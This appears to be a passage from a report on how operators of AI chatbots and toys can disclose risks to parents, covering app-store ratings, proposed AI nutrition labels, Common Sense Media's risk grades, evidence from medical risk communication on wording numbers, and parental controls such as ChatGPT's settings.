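An app-store rating covers only the app, but many general assistants also run as websites. A child who opens one in a browser never sees the store page, and an age limit on apps doesn't block the site. Parents would need a web filter to block it, and they may not control the filter on a school computer.

Parents often buy AI toys from a shop or an online retailer. If a toy needs a companion app, a parent may install it on their own phone, where the child's age limit doesn't apply. A simple app for connecting the toy to the internet could also look suitable for everyone, but its rating may not cover what the toy says to a 5-year-old, which is what the parent needs to know.

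A company may add a chatbot to an app that a parent approved years earlier. Apple's 2025 instruction requires the developer to account for the chatbot's output in the app's age rating, but the store still shows one age for the whole app. A parent who sees 13+ on a messaging app can't tell whether the rating reflects the chatbot or something else, and may not know that the app contains a chatbot.

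## Nutrition labels and independent risk ratings

Nutrition labels and risk ratings could cover what app-store ratings leave out, such as websites and AI toys. A nutrition label is a short table that lists the same types of facts for every product in a category, so that parents can compare them. A risk rating is an overall grade, such as "high risk", that an assessor gives a product after testing it.

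### What the proposed labels contain

The World Economic Forum (2022) proposed an "AI labelling system" for children's products in a voluntary toolkit for companies. SoapBox Labs' *The World Economic Forum's New AI and Children Toolkit* (2022), a blog post by a maker of speech recognition for children, lists the label's six fields: age range, data use, AI use, accessibility, sensors (cameras and microphones) and networks (whether users can socialise with others). Companies would print the label on the packaging and make it available online through a QR code. The World Economic Forum's *Guide for Parents and Guardians* adds advice on buying toys, apps and smart speakers.

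The toolkit came out eight months before ChatGPT, and its fields suit devices that collect data better than chatbots that compose their own replies. For the example tutor, the label might list ages 11 to 13, chats kept for a year, AI used to answer questions, screen reader support, no camera or microphone, and no contact with other users (all details invented). A parent who read the whole label still wouldn't learn that the tutor fails to point a child to help in 3% of conversations that mention self-harm.

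In *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2025) later suggested, but didn't build or test, an "AI character nutrition label" covering a character's declared age, expected emotional tone, likely behaviours and boundaries. They showed eight parents and 13 experts in developmental psychology excerpts from young people's real conversations on Character.AI. Participants worried that even a character familiar from a book could behave in an adult or manipulative way, because outsiders can't see its creator's instructions. Ordinary users create many of these characters, so the label would describe what a creator intended, and the chatbot might behave differently.

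California lawmakers considered making a label compulsory. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's bill AB 1064, which Common Sense Media sponsored, defined a "system information label" for AI products likely to be used by children. The April 2025 text, kept in the AI policy archive AGORA as *Leading Ethical AI Development (LEAD) for Kids Act April 2025* (2025), required the label to cover a product's purpose, how it works, its risk level and its potential adverse impacts. The definition also mentioned data sources, and a comparison of drafts by the bill tracker LegiPlex shows it in the earlier text too.

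Developers would have had to produce the label by July 2028, and a new state board would have written the detailed rules. *Leading Ethical AI Development (LEAD) for Kids Act* (2025), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes four risk levels: low, moderate, high and prohibited. Developers would have classified their own products first, weighing the likelihood and severity of harm against the benefits, and independent auditors would have checked them later. A public registry would have put each label beside summaries of audits and incident reports, so a journalist could have compared a company's label with the reported incidents.

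Lawmakers soon removed the label, the board and the registry, which are missing from the May 23, 2025 version summarised in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Leading Ethical AI Development (LEAD) for Kids Act* (2025). The sponsors' fact sheet, *LEAD for Kids Act*, attributes the cuts to "budget and other concerns" and says they reduced the projected cost from several million dollars to the low hundreds of thousands. The California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *Leading Ethical AI Development (LEAD) for Kids Act* (2025) later put the Department of Justice's costs at about $500,000 or less.

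The fact sheet doesn't list the other concerns. Industry groups had criticized the board's powers, the bill's definitions, families' right to sue and the effect on free speech, and CCIA's *Floor Alert on CA AB 1064* (2025) shows that they still opposed the bill after the amendments. Their published objections contain little about the label itself. The label was probably dropped because it depended on an expensive board, not because anyone had shown that parents wouldn't use it. PRIA's *Leading Ethical AI Development (LEAD) for Kids Act*, another tracker's page, records that the governor vetoed what remained of the bill. By then the bill was about restricting companion chatbots, so the veto wasn't a decision about labels.

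*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) is the newest proposal, and it puts test results on the label. Ten models were tested in 48,540 conversations with simulated teenagers and adults. An automated grader judged each conversation against one of 809 criteria. Some criteria describe helpful behaviour, such as encouraging friendships, and others describe harmful behaviour. The "AI nutrition labels" summarise each model's pass rates and link to the underlying tests. The simulated users tried to provoke failures, so the rates don't describe ordinary use. The tests also covered only the models, not the products built on them.

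### Which fields would change a decision

A field earns its place on a label if a parent would do something different after reading it.

| Field | Proposal | Decision it could change |
|---|---|---|
| Age range | World Economic Forum | From what age to allow the product |
| Data use | World Economic Forum | Whether to allow it, and with which data settings |
| Cameras and microphones | World Economic Forum | Whether a toy may stay in a bedroom |
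| Contact with other users | World Economic Forum | Whether to allow it, or to switch contact off |
| Accessibility | World Economic Forum | Whether it suits a child with a disability |
| Use of AI, or how it works | World Economic Forum; AB 1064 | Seldom any, except for toys |
| Data sources | AB 1064 | Seldom any |
| Purpose | AB 1064 | When to step in, if the child starts using it for something else |
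| Risk level | AB 1064 | Whether to allow it |
| Potential adverse impacts | AB 1064 | How closely to supervise, and what to look for |
| Character's age, tone, behaviours and boundaries | Yu and colleagues | Which characters to allow |
| Pass rates in tests | Archiwaranguprok and colleagues | Which of two products to choose |

"Uses AI" is the least useful field on a chatbot's label. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) describes an experiment in which 98% to 99% of participants knew they had talked to an AI, including those who saw no label. In the unlabelled group, 29.5% remembered seeing a label. A prominent AI label didn't make the chatbot less persuasive, but telling participants that it was trying to persuade them did. For a companion chatbot, a line such as "sends messages to a child who stops replying" would probably be more useful than "contains AI". The AI field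 still makes sense on a soft toy, since a grandparent could easily buy one without realising it contains a chatbot.

Data sources matter more in medicine. Gerke (2023), in *“Nutrition Facts Labels” for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning-Based Medical Devices*, gives the example of a skin cancer tool that was trained mainly on pictures of white skin and misses a melanoma on a Black patient. A dermatologist who read that on a label could examine the mole another way. A parent can do nothing comparable with a list of the websites a homework chatbot learned from. The equivalent for families would be a statement of whom the operator tested the product with, such as "tested with simulated 11- to 13-year-olds, in English only".

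The results of Archiwaranguprok and colleagues suggest that a parent choosing between two products would learn more from a label's figures on harmful behaviour than from those on helpful behaviour. The ten models avoided harmful behaviour between 30% and 68% of the time, a wider range than the 59% to 75% for showing helpful behaviour. The figures should also be for the child's age group. On average, the models did better with teenagers than with adults, but they were 27 percentage points less likely to offer teenagers small steps to try for themselves, which is what a parent wants from a tutor.

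Neither the World Economic Forum's six fields nor the ones AB 1064 listed include a failure rate or the date of the last test. Gerke argues that labels for medical devices that keep learning should be "dynamic", changing as the device does. A printed box can't change after it is sold, but its QR code can link to a page that is updated.

Parents may also need these facts later than a label's designers expect. For *Understanding U.S. Users' Security and Privacy Transparency Needs for Consumer-Facing Generative AI*, Cao, Dong and colleagues (2026) interviewed 21 adult users. Fourteen had chosen a tool mainly for its popularity, and ten of those took popularity as a sign that it was secure. Information about security and privacy rarely affected which tool people chose, but once they were using one, doubts about its security and privacy limited what they used it for and led some to give it up.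 The sample was small and not selected to represent parents, but the findings are a reason to put the label in the app's settings as well as on the sales page.

### What food, hygiene, privacy and security labels achieved

Food labels have the longest record. *A Meta-Analysis of Food Labeling Effects on Consumer Diet Behaviors and Industry Practices* (Shangguan et al., 2019) pooled 60 studies of various label formats. Labelling reduced people's calorie intake by about 7% and their fat intake by about 11%. Manufacturers cut the sodium in their products by 9% and the trans fat by 64%. The trans fat reduction was the largest change in the study, and it reached even shoppers who never looked at a label. It can't all be credited to labelling, because trans fat was also attracting bans and bad publicity in those years.

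Since 2016, Chile has required packaged foods high in sugar, salt, saturated fat or calories to carry a black octagonal warning on the front for each limit they exceed. *An evaluation of Chile's Law of Food Labeling and Advertising on sugar-sweetened beverage purchases* (Taillie and colleagues, 2020) found that purchases of drinks that qualified for a warning fell by about 24%. Calories from all drinks fell by only 7.5%, partly because households bought more drinks without a warning. Reyes and colleagues (2020) found that the share of products over at least one limit dropped from 51% to 44% as manufacturers changed their recipes. Chile restricted advertising to children and sales in schools at the same time, so the effect of the labels alone is unknown.

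Families could make a similar switch from a companion app with a warning to a general assistant without one.

Restaurant hygiene grades are a less certain success than they once seemed. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) reported the well-known finding that grade cards in Los Angeles cut hospital admissions for food-related illness by 20%. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) re-examined that finding with better data. Southern California had the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history before Los Angeles introduced the grades, so illness would have fallen afterwards anyway. Neighbouring counties that hadn't changed their grading showed the same apparent improvement. Diners and restaurants may still have responded to the grades, but there is no longer evidence that fewer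 people fell ill as a result.

Grades can also lose their meaning. *Fudging the Nudge* (Ho, 2012) found that nearly every restaurant in San Diego received an A. An inspector can avoid an argument with the owner by giving an A instead of a B. A chatbot assessor who depends on companies for access would face similar pressure.

Companies fill in their own app privacy labels, and hardly anyone checks them. *See No Evil* (2023), by Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, compared the labels of 40 popular Google Play apps with the apps' privacy policies and found discrepancies in nearly 80% of them. Even accurate labels can be hard to use. Zhang and colleagues interviewed 24 iPhone users for *How Usable Are iOS App Privacy Labels?* (2022), and the users found the labels' structure confusing and the terms unfamiliar. They also complained that the labels weren't connected to the settings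 that control an app's access to data. A parent who reads "collects audio" should be able to tap that line and switch the microphone off.

Labels for connected devices, such as cameras and baby monitors, have mostly been tested in experiments. *Which Privacy and Security Attributes Most Impact Consumers' Risk Perception and Willingness to Purchase IoT Devices?* (Emami-Naeini et al., 2021) reports that, in an online survey of 1,371 people, most facts on a label changed how risky a device seemed and how willing people were to buy it. Participants weren't spending their own money, and a device's popularity may matter more in a shop. Singapore uses such a label, with four levels. For the lower two, the manufacturer declares that the device meets the requirements, and for the upper two, an approved laboratory tests it, so the level shows how thoroughly the device has been checked. None of the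 proposed AI labels includes this information, though it would be easy to add.

### Common Sense Media's grades

Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessments*, the page that collects its reviews, compares them to nutrition labels. In practice they work more like restaurant grades with a long inspection report attached. Each product gets an overall risk level and a written review, and reviewers assess it against eight principles:

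- put people first
- be effective
- prioritise fairness
- help people connect
- be trustworthy
- use data responsibly
- keep kids and teens safe
- be transparent and accountable

Published risk grades run from "minimal" or "low" through "moderate" and "high" to "unacceptable". Tech & Learning's *Navigate AI with New Risk Assessments from Common Sense Media*, an article for teachers, lists Khanmigo as low, ChatGPT as moderate, Perplexity (an AI search tool) as high, and the AI companions Character.AI, Replika and Nomi as unacceptable. Common Sense Media has since raised ChatGPT's grade to high.

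It is harder to establish how test results turn into a grade. Common Sense Media has set a 95% threshold for crisis referrals, but its overview page gives no weights for the eight principles and no rule for how far one bad result lowers the overall grade. Expert judgement allows a reviewer to react to a failure that nobody thought to put in a formula. But a company graded "high" can't work out what it would have to fix to reach "moderate", as it could under PEGI's rules for games.

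Grades change on no fixed schedule. The grade for Gemini's teen version went from low risk to high. The Tech & Learning article now shows the new grade next to the old description, which calls Gemini "aligned with responsible AI use for older students". Old assessments also stay up after the products change. The list of reviews includes one of ChatGPT-5, although OpenAI has since released newer models. Testers assessed Character.AI in April 2025, before the company ended open-ended chat with its characters for under-18s. Parents should check when a review was done before relying on its grade.

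Common Sense Media has ties to some of the companies whose products it grades. Its funders include Craig Newmark's foundation, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation, though it says funders have no say in its scores. In 2024 it began a partnership with OpenAI on guidelines and teaching materials, and in January 2026 the two put forward a joint ballot proposal in California on children's AI safety. It also campaigns for laws on the products it grades, including AB 1064. Its grades might be too lenient because of the funding or too harsh because of the campaigning. There is no obvious sign of leniency, since it judged both ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude unacceptable for mental health support. Outsiders could check for either bias if it published every prompt and reply from its tests.

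Companies dispute the ratings but sometimes act on them. When Gemini received its high-risk rating in September 2025, Google told TechCrunch that it had safeguards for under-18s and suspected that the testers had used features teenagers couldn't access. It also conceded that some replies hadn't worked as intended and said it had added protections.

Two products can have the same store rating but different risk grades. If OpenAI declared that ChatGPT gives medical information only infrequently, Apple's rules could produce a 13+, the same age as for the example tutor. Common Sense Media rates ChatGPT "high" risk and Khanmigo, the real product most like the example tutor, "low". The store rating depends on topics, and homework covers many of the same topics as general conversation. The risk grade also reflects how the product responds. Identical age ratings don't help a parent choose between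 a tutor and a general assistant, but the risk grades help quite a lot.

### A table, a grade or a warning

A table of facts suits families with a particular concern. In tests by Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, the model GLM-5.2 came ninth of ten for helpful behaviour overall but first for supporting creative work. A parent whose child writes stories would miss that if they saw only an average. A table also lets journalists and rivals compare products, which puts pressure on companies even if few parents read it. However, parents have to weigh the facts themselves, and experience with privacy labels suggests that many of the facts will be wrong unless someone outside the company checks them.

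A single grade is quicker to read, and an assessor has already weighed the results, but the choice of weights can change a product's rank. GPT-5.6 Luna ranked second for avoiding harm when Archiwaranguprok and colleagues counted every conversation equally, and fourth when they counted every set of tests equally. On four criteria that several human experts reviewed, pairs of experts agreed in only 44% to 73% of cases, so small differences between grades mean little. Averaging can also hide a dangerous fault. Suppose a rival to the example tutor scores 99% on nine tests but, on a tenth, points a child to help after only 70% of mentions of self-harm (figures invented). Its average of 96.1% looks like an A. An assessor can prevent this by capping the overall grade at the level of the worst severe failure.

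Warning labels on the worst products require the least effort from parents, and Chile's experience suggests that manufacturers will work to avoid them. Companies may then do only enough to stay just below the limit, and parents may take a missing warning as a sign of safety. Warnings also have to be specific. Parents interviewed by Yu and colleagues saw no use in tiers called "Level 1" and "Level 2" and wanted five to ten concrete examples in each. "Often fails to offer help when a child mentions self-harm" is more specific than "high risk".

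The formats can be combined. Cao and colleagues describe "multi-layer" labels, which put a short message above the details. For children's AI products, the best-supported combination pairs a specific warning on the front for any severe failure above a published limit with a table of checked facts one tap away. An overall grade fits best in a charity's review, where the reviewer can explain the judgement behind it. An operator shouldn't grade its own product, but it can fill in a table for others to check.

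If a regulator required a warning on any product that misses more than a set percentage of crisis referrals, the rule would also have to fix the mix of test conversations. Otherwise, operators would choose a mix that avoids the warning. Suppose the limit were 5%. The example tutor misses 3% and would carry no warning (figures invented). But if all its failures followed hints and the regulator tested only with hints, the rate would be 6% and the same tutor would need one.

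## Words and numbers that parents understand

A warning or a table of facts can help only if parents understand its words and numbers as the operator meant them. Experiments in medicine have compared many ways of wording a risk. Few researchers have tested AI disclosures on parents, so operators have to take most of their advice on wording from medicine and check that it works for their own readers.

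### Finding the gaps in what parents believe

An operator could list dozens of facts about its chatbot. The mental-models method narrows the list to facts that readers need and don't already know. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed it for risks such as radon gas in homes. Experts first map what causes the harm and what can prevent it. Interviewers then ask ordinary people open questions before showing them any material, so that people describe the risk in their own way. The researchers compare the answers with the experts' map, survey a larger group to see how common each mistake is, and write only about the gaps that could change a decision. They then test the draft on new readers.

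Many homeowners, for instance, thought radon contaminated a house permanently, so they saw little point in testing. Correcting that belief could change what they did, but a lesson on radioactive decay probably wouldn't.

*Knowledge translation of the HELPinKIDS clinical practice guideline* describes a similar process for a leaflet on easing the pain of children's vaccinations. Researchers held three sets of interviews, with 8 to 21 new parents in each. Interviewers first asked what parents already knew and thought about the pain, then showed them the draft.

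Nobody appears to have published a full mental-models study of parents and chatbots, but recent surveys and interviews give some idea of what one would find. For *What parents say about their teen's AI use*, McClain, Anderson and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,458 US parents of 13- to 17-year-olds for the Pew Research Center. Of the parents, 51% said their teenager used chatbots, while 64% of teenagers said they used them. About three in ten parents weren't sure, which may explain most of the gap.

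In Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026), roughly six in ten parents accepted chatbots for schoolwork, but only 18% accepted them for emotional support or advice. About 30% of parents in lower-income households accepted them for emotional support, so an operator shouldn't assume that every parent objects to it. Fewer than a third of parents overall accepted casual conversation with chatbots, which 16% of teenagers had tried.

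In interviews for *Understanding Parents' Desires in Moderating Children's Interactions with GenAI Chatbots* (2026), 24 parents judged a chatbot's replies by how they would make a child feel, what the child might do next, and whether the chatbot had understood what the child meant. Many called an accurate reply unsafe if a child was unlikely to understand it. In *Understanding Parents' Complex Views of AI for Children's Pretend Play* (2026), parents worried about emotional attachment, loss of imagination and their own inability to manage a child's use. They opposed AI in play unless they clearly understood how it worked and how it would affect their children over time.

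Common Sense Media's *How parents view AI-enabled toys for young children*, a survey of 1,004 parents of children up to age 8, found that more than eight in ten were concerned about AI toys collecting children's personal information. Disclosures need to tell these parents what data a particular product keeps, rather than persuade them that data matters.

The table applies the method to the example tutor (its details are invented).

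| What many parents believe | What the operator knows | Decision the gap could change | Include it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots are acceptable for schoolwork but not for emotional support | Children sometimes mention self-harm to a homework tutor | Whether to leave open-ended chat on | Yes |
| A reply is safe if it is kind and a child can follow it | A kind, clear reply can be wrong or leave out where to find help | Whether the child should check answers | Yes |
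| AI products collect children's data | The tutor keeps chats for a year | Whether to delete them | Yes, as a fact without a general warning |
| AI will change the world as much as the internet and electricity did | Nobody can yet say | None | No |

Nearly two in three parents held the last belief in a survey that Common Sense Media (2026) published in March, but no decision about the tutor depends on that belief. The first two rows are partly guesswork because none of the surveys asked about a homework tutor. The operator should interview parents of 11- to 13-year-olds before finalizing those rows.

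### The drug facts box

The best-known experiments on tables of risks concern the drug facts box, a one-page table of what happened to people who took a drug and people who didn't. Schwartz and Woloshin (2013) summarise their tests of it in *The Drug Facts Box*. In the first, 97% of 203 people correctly read a percentage from the table. In another, 274 people used a table about a breast cancer drug, with nine rows and two columns of data, and answered about four in five questions correctly.

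In a national trial with 231 people, 68% of those who saw adverts with the box chose the better of two heartburn drugs, compared with 31% of those who saw ordinary adverts. But ordinary drug adverts seldom say how well a drug works, so the benefit may have come from the information itself rather than from presenting it in a table. Schwartz and Woloshin also held shares in Informulary, a company they had co-founded, so independent tests of the box would be more useful.

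In *Risk communication in tables versus text*, Brick, McDowell and Freeman (2020) gave 2,305 UK adults the same facts in either a table or text, about antibiotics for children's ear infections or flu vaccine for older people. People given the table answered 79.6% of questions correctly, compared with 69.7% for those given the text. The format made no difference to which treatment people would recommend to a relative.

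Six weeks later, without the material in front of them, the two groups answered only 29.8% and 27.7% correctly. Parents will forget the example tutor's figures just as quickly, so they need to be able to find the disclosure again when a problem comes up.

### "Rare", "3%" and "3 in 100"

Words such as "rare" and "common" tend to suggest a higher risk than the writer intends. *Words or numbers?* (Büchter, Fechtelpeter and colleagues, 2014) pooled ten randomised trials in which people read about side effects in either words or numbers. The words came from a European scale for medicine leaflets, where "common" means at least 1 in 100 but fewer than 1 in 10, and "rare" means at least 1 in 10,000 but fewer than 1 in 1,000. People who read the words estimated much higher risks than people who read the numbers.

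*Regulatory Interventions for Package Inserts and Patient Medication Information* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with 120 patients taking statins. Patients who read "common" estimated the risk at 34.2% on average, while those who read the equivalent number estimated 8.1%. For "rare", the averages were 18.0% and 2.1%. In *Risk communication in clinical trials*, patients chose words to match given risks. For a risk of 1 in 200, 45% chose "common" and only 29% chose "uncommon", the official term.

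The example tutor's 3% failure rate for self-harm counts as "common" on the European scale, though an operator would probably prefer to write "rarely". Parents couldn't learn the rate from either word. Putting a word beside the number doesn't solve the problem either. In a 339-person trial reviewed by Yang and colleagues, that combination raised estimates for every side effect tested, four of them significantly.

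Numbers convey probability better than words, but far from perfectly. In the trials that Büchter and colleagues pooled, only 9% to 50% of people who saw a number could give the correct probability afterwards. Two groups of British researchers ran all ten trials, mostly with imaginary illnesses, so parents reading about risks to a real child might respond differently.

Leaving numbers out can also make a risk seem larger. In *Presenting decision-relevant numerical information to Dutch women aged 50–70*, women who saw no probabilities for a hormone treatment rated its risk higher than women who saw the probabilities in a picture.

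The evidence doesn't settle whether to write "3%" or "3 in 100". Woloshin and Schwartz tested five number formats on nearly 3,000 US adults, and percentages alone did at least as well as percentages with counts. The differences were small. People answered between 13 and 14 of the 18 questions correctly on average, according to NEJM Clinician, a digest for doctors. *Evidence-based risk communication* (Zipkin, Umscheid and Keating, 2014) reviewed the wider research and called the comparison inconclusive.

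Some of the disagreement is about definitions. In 2011, a Cochrane review (a survey of medical evidence) favoured "natural frequencies", while the trial by Woloshin and Schwartz found they weren't the best format. Gigerenzer, a psychologist who helped introduce the term, explains in *What are natural frequencies?* (2011) that the review and the trial used it for different things. It originally meant a set of linked counts from one group of people, such as how many have a disease and how many of those test positive, so a single "3 in 100" doesn't qualify.

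The format can still affect how large a risk feels. In *Effects of likelihood framing on side effect expectations and nocebo side effects*, people expected a fever after a flu vaccine more strongly when they saw the risk as a count than as a percentage. A company that wanted to play down a fault could therefore choose percentages.

For the example tutor, the phrase "3 out of every 100 conversations" has the advantage that the writer can't leave out what the 3 is a share of. But readers may mistake the 100 for the number of conversations tested. In the experiment by Brick and colleagues, about 8% of those who left comments thought that "out of 100" or "out of 1,000" was the number of people studied, and many called it too small. The operator should therefore give the number of tests separately.

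### Absolute risks and matching denominators

A relative risk compares two risks without giving the size of either. In 1995, media reports and letters sent to UK doctors warned that newer contraceptive pills raised the risk of blood clots by 100%. Many women stopped taking them, which led to unwanted pregnancies and abortions. Büchter and colleagues note that the absolute increase was only 0.014%. Relative figures can exaggerate benefits too. An advert claimed that Lipitor, a cholesterol drug, cut the risk of stroke "by nearly half", when the risks being compared were 2.8% and 1.5% over four years.

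Even readers who are told the starting risk may be unable to calculate how much it changes. *A randomized comparison of patients' understanding of number needed to treat* gave patients a baseline risk and compared several ways of stating a drug's benefit. Patients interpreted the relative reduction best, but only 21% of those given that figure and 17% of those given the absolute difference correctly calculated the drug's effect on the baseline risk.

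Counts also need the same denominator. *Using Visual Aids to Improve Communication of Risks about Health* gives the example of a drug trial in which 80 of 800 people who didn't take the drug died of a heart attack, compared with 5 of 100 who did. The risk only fell from 10% to 5%, but at a glance the drug seems to prevent nearly all the deaths because 5 is so much smaller than 80.

Witteman, Chipenda Dansokho and colleagues (2015) combined these lessons in an experiment with 407 US parents and guardians, reported in *Risk Communication, Values Clarification, and Vaccination Decisions*. They randomly gave participants either the government's usual text on children's flu vaccine or a version with absolute risks. Parents in the second group read that about 86 of every 10 million vaccinated children would go to hospital because of flu, compared with 367 of every 10 million unvaccinated children.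 The researchers did the subtraction for them, stating that 281 children would avoid hospital.

Some parents in each group also moved sliders to show how much each risk mattered to them, then saw which choice fitted their answers. Parents who had both the numbers and the sliders were more likely to say they would vaccinate. Among the 116 parents who answered a follow-up survey six months later, neither the numbers nor the sliders had a direct effect on vaccination, and practical obstacles seemed to get in the way.

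### Pictures and admissions of doubt

A picture of 100 small figures, with the affected ones in another colour, lets parents see a risk without doing arithmetic. In the largest experiment with parents, researchers gave 4,685 of them the same facts about a study of pain control for children after surgery, as text, tables or such pictures. Parents who saw the pictures understood both the exact numbers and the general point better, whether or not they were good with numbers. But they also thought the risks were lower and the benefits higher than the other parents did, so an operator that uses a picture should check that it doesn't lead parents to underestimate the risk.

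The type of picture seems to matter less. *Comparing the impact of an icon array versus a bar graph* found no significant difference in understanding among 407 adults. In *How Should We Communicate Information Regarding Birth Choices to Women?*, a survey of 858 people, 771 of them parents, typical estimates of a risk were similar across several graphics. *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 1* (Ancker, Benda and colleagues, 2025), a review of 99 articles, found that people remembered risks better from human figures than from blocks. A commentary on the same review, *Insufficient evidence for interactive or animated graphics for communicating probability*, reaches the conclusion in its title, so the operator needn't pay for animation.

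In another trial by Schwartz and Woloshin, with 2,944 people, short explanations of what researchers didn't yet know led to better choices, although writers often fear that admitting doubt will confuse people. Of those told that new drugs have a shorter safety record, 53% chose an older drug over an equally effective new one, compared with 34% of those who weren't told. Of those told that lower cholesterol doesn't necessarily mean fewer heart attacks, 71% chose the drug with proven benefits, compared with 59% of those who weren't told.

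This supports using a plain sentence to say what a test can't show. There is much less evidence on giving parents a range, such as "between 2% and 5%". Of the 218 findings that Ancker and colleagues collected, only five compared ways of showing uncertainty.

### The example tutor's three results

The operator found that the tutor failed to tell a child where to get help in 3% of conversations mentioning self-harm, got 1 answer in 50 wrong, and produced no sexual content in 300 tests. These figures and those in the table are invented.

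| Poor version | Fault | Version for parents |
|---|---|---|
| "The tutor rarely misses a mention of self-harm." | Vague adverb | "In our tests, when a child mentioned self-harm, the tutor failed to say where to find help in 3 out of every 100 conversations. We ran 600 tests." |
| "The tutor misses a third fewer mentions of self-harm than last year." | Relative risk without a baseline | The same sentences as above |
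| "98% of answers are correct." | Rate per answer, when a parent needs one per month | "A child who asks 80 questions a month will get one or two wrong answers on average." |
| "Our tests found no sexual content." | Missing denominator | "We found no sexual content in 300 tests, but 300 tests are too few to rule it out." |

The claim of "a third fewer" could be true and still mislead. Suppose last year's version failed 27 of 600 tests and this year's failed 18. The rate would have fallen from 4.5% to 3%, a difference that chance could easily produce. Parents also have to decide whether to use this year's tutor, so the comparison with last year's belongs in the technical document.

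Parents want to know how often their own child will get a wrong answer, but "98% of answers are correct" describes the tutor's overall accuracy. The rewritten line gives a monthly average, which parents can adjust for how much their child uses the tutor. A child who asks 20 questions a month will get a wrong answer about every two or three months. The self-harm figure stays as a rate per conversation because most children never raise the subject.

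The line on sexual content leaves out the upper limit of about 1%. Ancker and colleagues cite an experiment in which people found it harder to pick out information from phrases like "up to a 1 in 10 chance" than from a plain rate. The limit can go on a details page for readers who want it.

A company might prefer to write that the tutor points children to help in 97 out of every 100 such conversations. That is as accurate as saying it fails to do so in 3 out of every 100, but the wording can change how people respond. In a placebo trial described by Yang and colleagues, 54.5% of people who read the standard negative wording blamed the tablet for symptoms, compared with 39.2% of those who read a positive version. Expectations can partly cause side effects, so there is some reason to reassure patients. But a parent's expectations won't make the tutor fail, so the operator should state how often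 it fails.

No experiment shows that parents will understand these particular sentences. Someone skimming the first one might think that 3 in 100 children mention self-harm. The operator can check whether parents understand each line by asking a few of them to explain it in their own words.

### Length, reading skills and translation

Readers of long documents often fail to find the information they need. Yang and colleagues describe a study of three medicine leaflets that met European rules, in which readers found only 75% of the topics they looked for but understood about 90% of what they found. In an experiment with 128 people, a revised official template with different grouping, order and headings made information easier to find. Adding a summary at the top doesn't always help. In an 80-person comparison, people liked the summary but didn't find or understand more with it.

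The three rewritten results total 63 words, just under the 75 that people can probably process, according to an estimate cited by Ben-Shahar and Schneider. That leaves little room to tell parents what to do about each risk, so the operator should not add a fourth result to the first screen. Each result needs its own heading in words a parent would use, such as "Wrong answers" instead of "Accuracy limitations".

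Many adults find numbers hard. In the experiment by Brick and colleagues, 841 of the 2,305 people fell into the lowest of four groups for number skills. They understood less than others in either format, but the table seemed to help them at least as much. About 15% of those who left comments wrote about the difficulty of the questions or explained why they might have done badly, and some seemed distressed. Using whole numbers and doing the sums for parents spares them some of this. Ancker and colleagues also cite a large experiment in which people remembered percentages best without decimals, so "3%" is better than "3.0%".

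Online experiments may make parents look more skilled than they are. In the birth-choices survey, 77% of the parents said they never needed help with reading about health. An operator that tests its disclosure only on people like them won't learn how it works for a parent who reads slowly.

Translation is another reason to avoid "rare" and "common", because a translator has to find words that suggest the same frequency in another language. Numbers avoid that problem, and *Reflecting on the Universal Meaning of Numbers in Health and Risk Communication* (Schapira, 2025) points out that intuitions about probability exist across cultures. The words around the number can still be mistranslated. To check them, a second translator can put the text back into English without seeing the original, which may reveal that "failed to say where to find help" has become "refused to help".

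Even a perfect translation can give parents the wrong figure. If the operator tested the tutor only in English, the 3% may not apply to a child who writes to it in Polish. The operator should either state in the Polish disclosure that it tested only in English or run the tests again in Polish.

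## Linking each risk to something a parent can do

A parent can understand every number in a disclosure and still not know what to do. The disclosure should list an action beside each risk and state plainly how much risk remains after the parent takes it.

### What each action can change

| Action | What it can change | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Decline the product | Ends contact with that product's failures | The child may use another chatbot |
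| Wait | Allows time for independent tests, and the child gets older | Use at school or on a friend's phone |
| Use it together | The parent can respond to a bad reply at once | Any session the parent misses |
| Link accounts | Gives the parent settings and alerts | Chats on another account |
| Set time limits | Cuts total use and protects sleep | Bad replies during permitted hours |
| Switch off memory | Stops the chatbot from building on earlier chats | Attachment within one long chat |
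| Turn on alerts | Tells the parent about some crises | Crises the system misses |
| Talk with the child | The child knows which adult to turn to | The child may still keep quiet |
| Report or return it | May get a fault fixed or money back | Harm already done |

Parents can prohibit one use of a product and allow others. Common Sense Media (2025) called ChatGPT valuable for learning but advised teenagers not to use it for emotional support. A disclosure can likewise advise against one kind of use if most of the product's failures occur there.

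Waiting can help when a product is new. On August 18, 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of protections and study tools for users aged 13 to 17. Seven weeks later, the Youth AI Safety Institute, a branch of Common Sense Media, published its assessment, *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), and changed ChatGPT's grade from "high" risk to "unacceptable" for everyone under 18. A parent who waited until October would have had this assessment as well as the company's announcement.

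The case for switching off memory is based more on reasoning than on trials. In Engadget's *How to set up ChatGPT's parental controls to protect your teen*, Josh Golin of the children's advocacy group Fairplay argues that a chatbot that remembers less about a user is less likely to form a relationship with them. That is plausible, and someone who uses the chatbot for homework loses little by switching memory off. But a chatbot without memory may miss a worrying pattern that builds up over several chats.

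Reporting a harmful reply may achieve nothing. For *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*, researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, posed as a 13-year-old in Ireland and sent OpenAI 20 reports of harmful replies in September 2025. Within two weeks they received one answer, which didn't identify the report it was about. An operator that tells parents to report harmful replies should also say who reads the reports and how soon parents can expect an answer.

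### Settings on ChatGPT and other products

OpenAI's help page *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* describes the main settings a parent can manage after linking accounts with a teenager.

| Setting | Default | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce sensitive content | On | Adds safeguards against graphic content, sexual or violent roleplay, viral challenges and extreme beauty ideals |
| Safety alerts | On | Notify the parent of some serious concerns |
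| Memory | On in most regions | Lets ChatGPT use saved memories to personalise replies |
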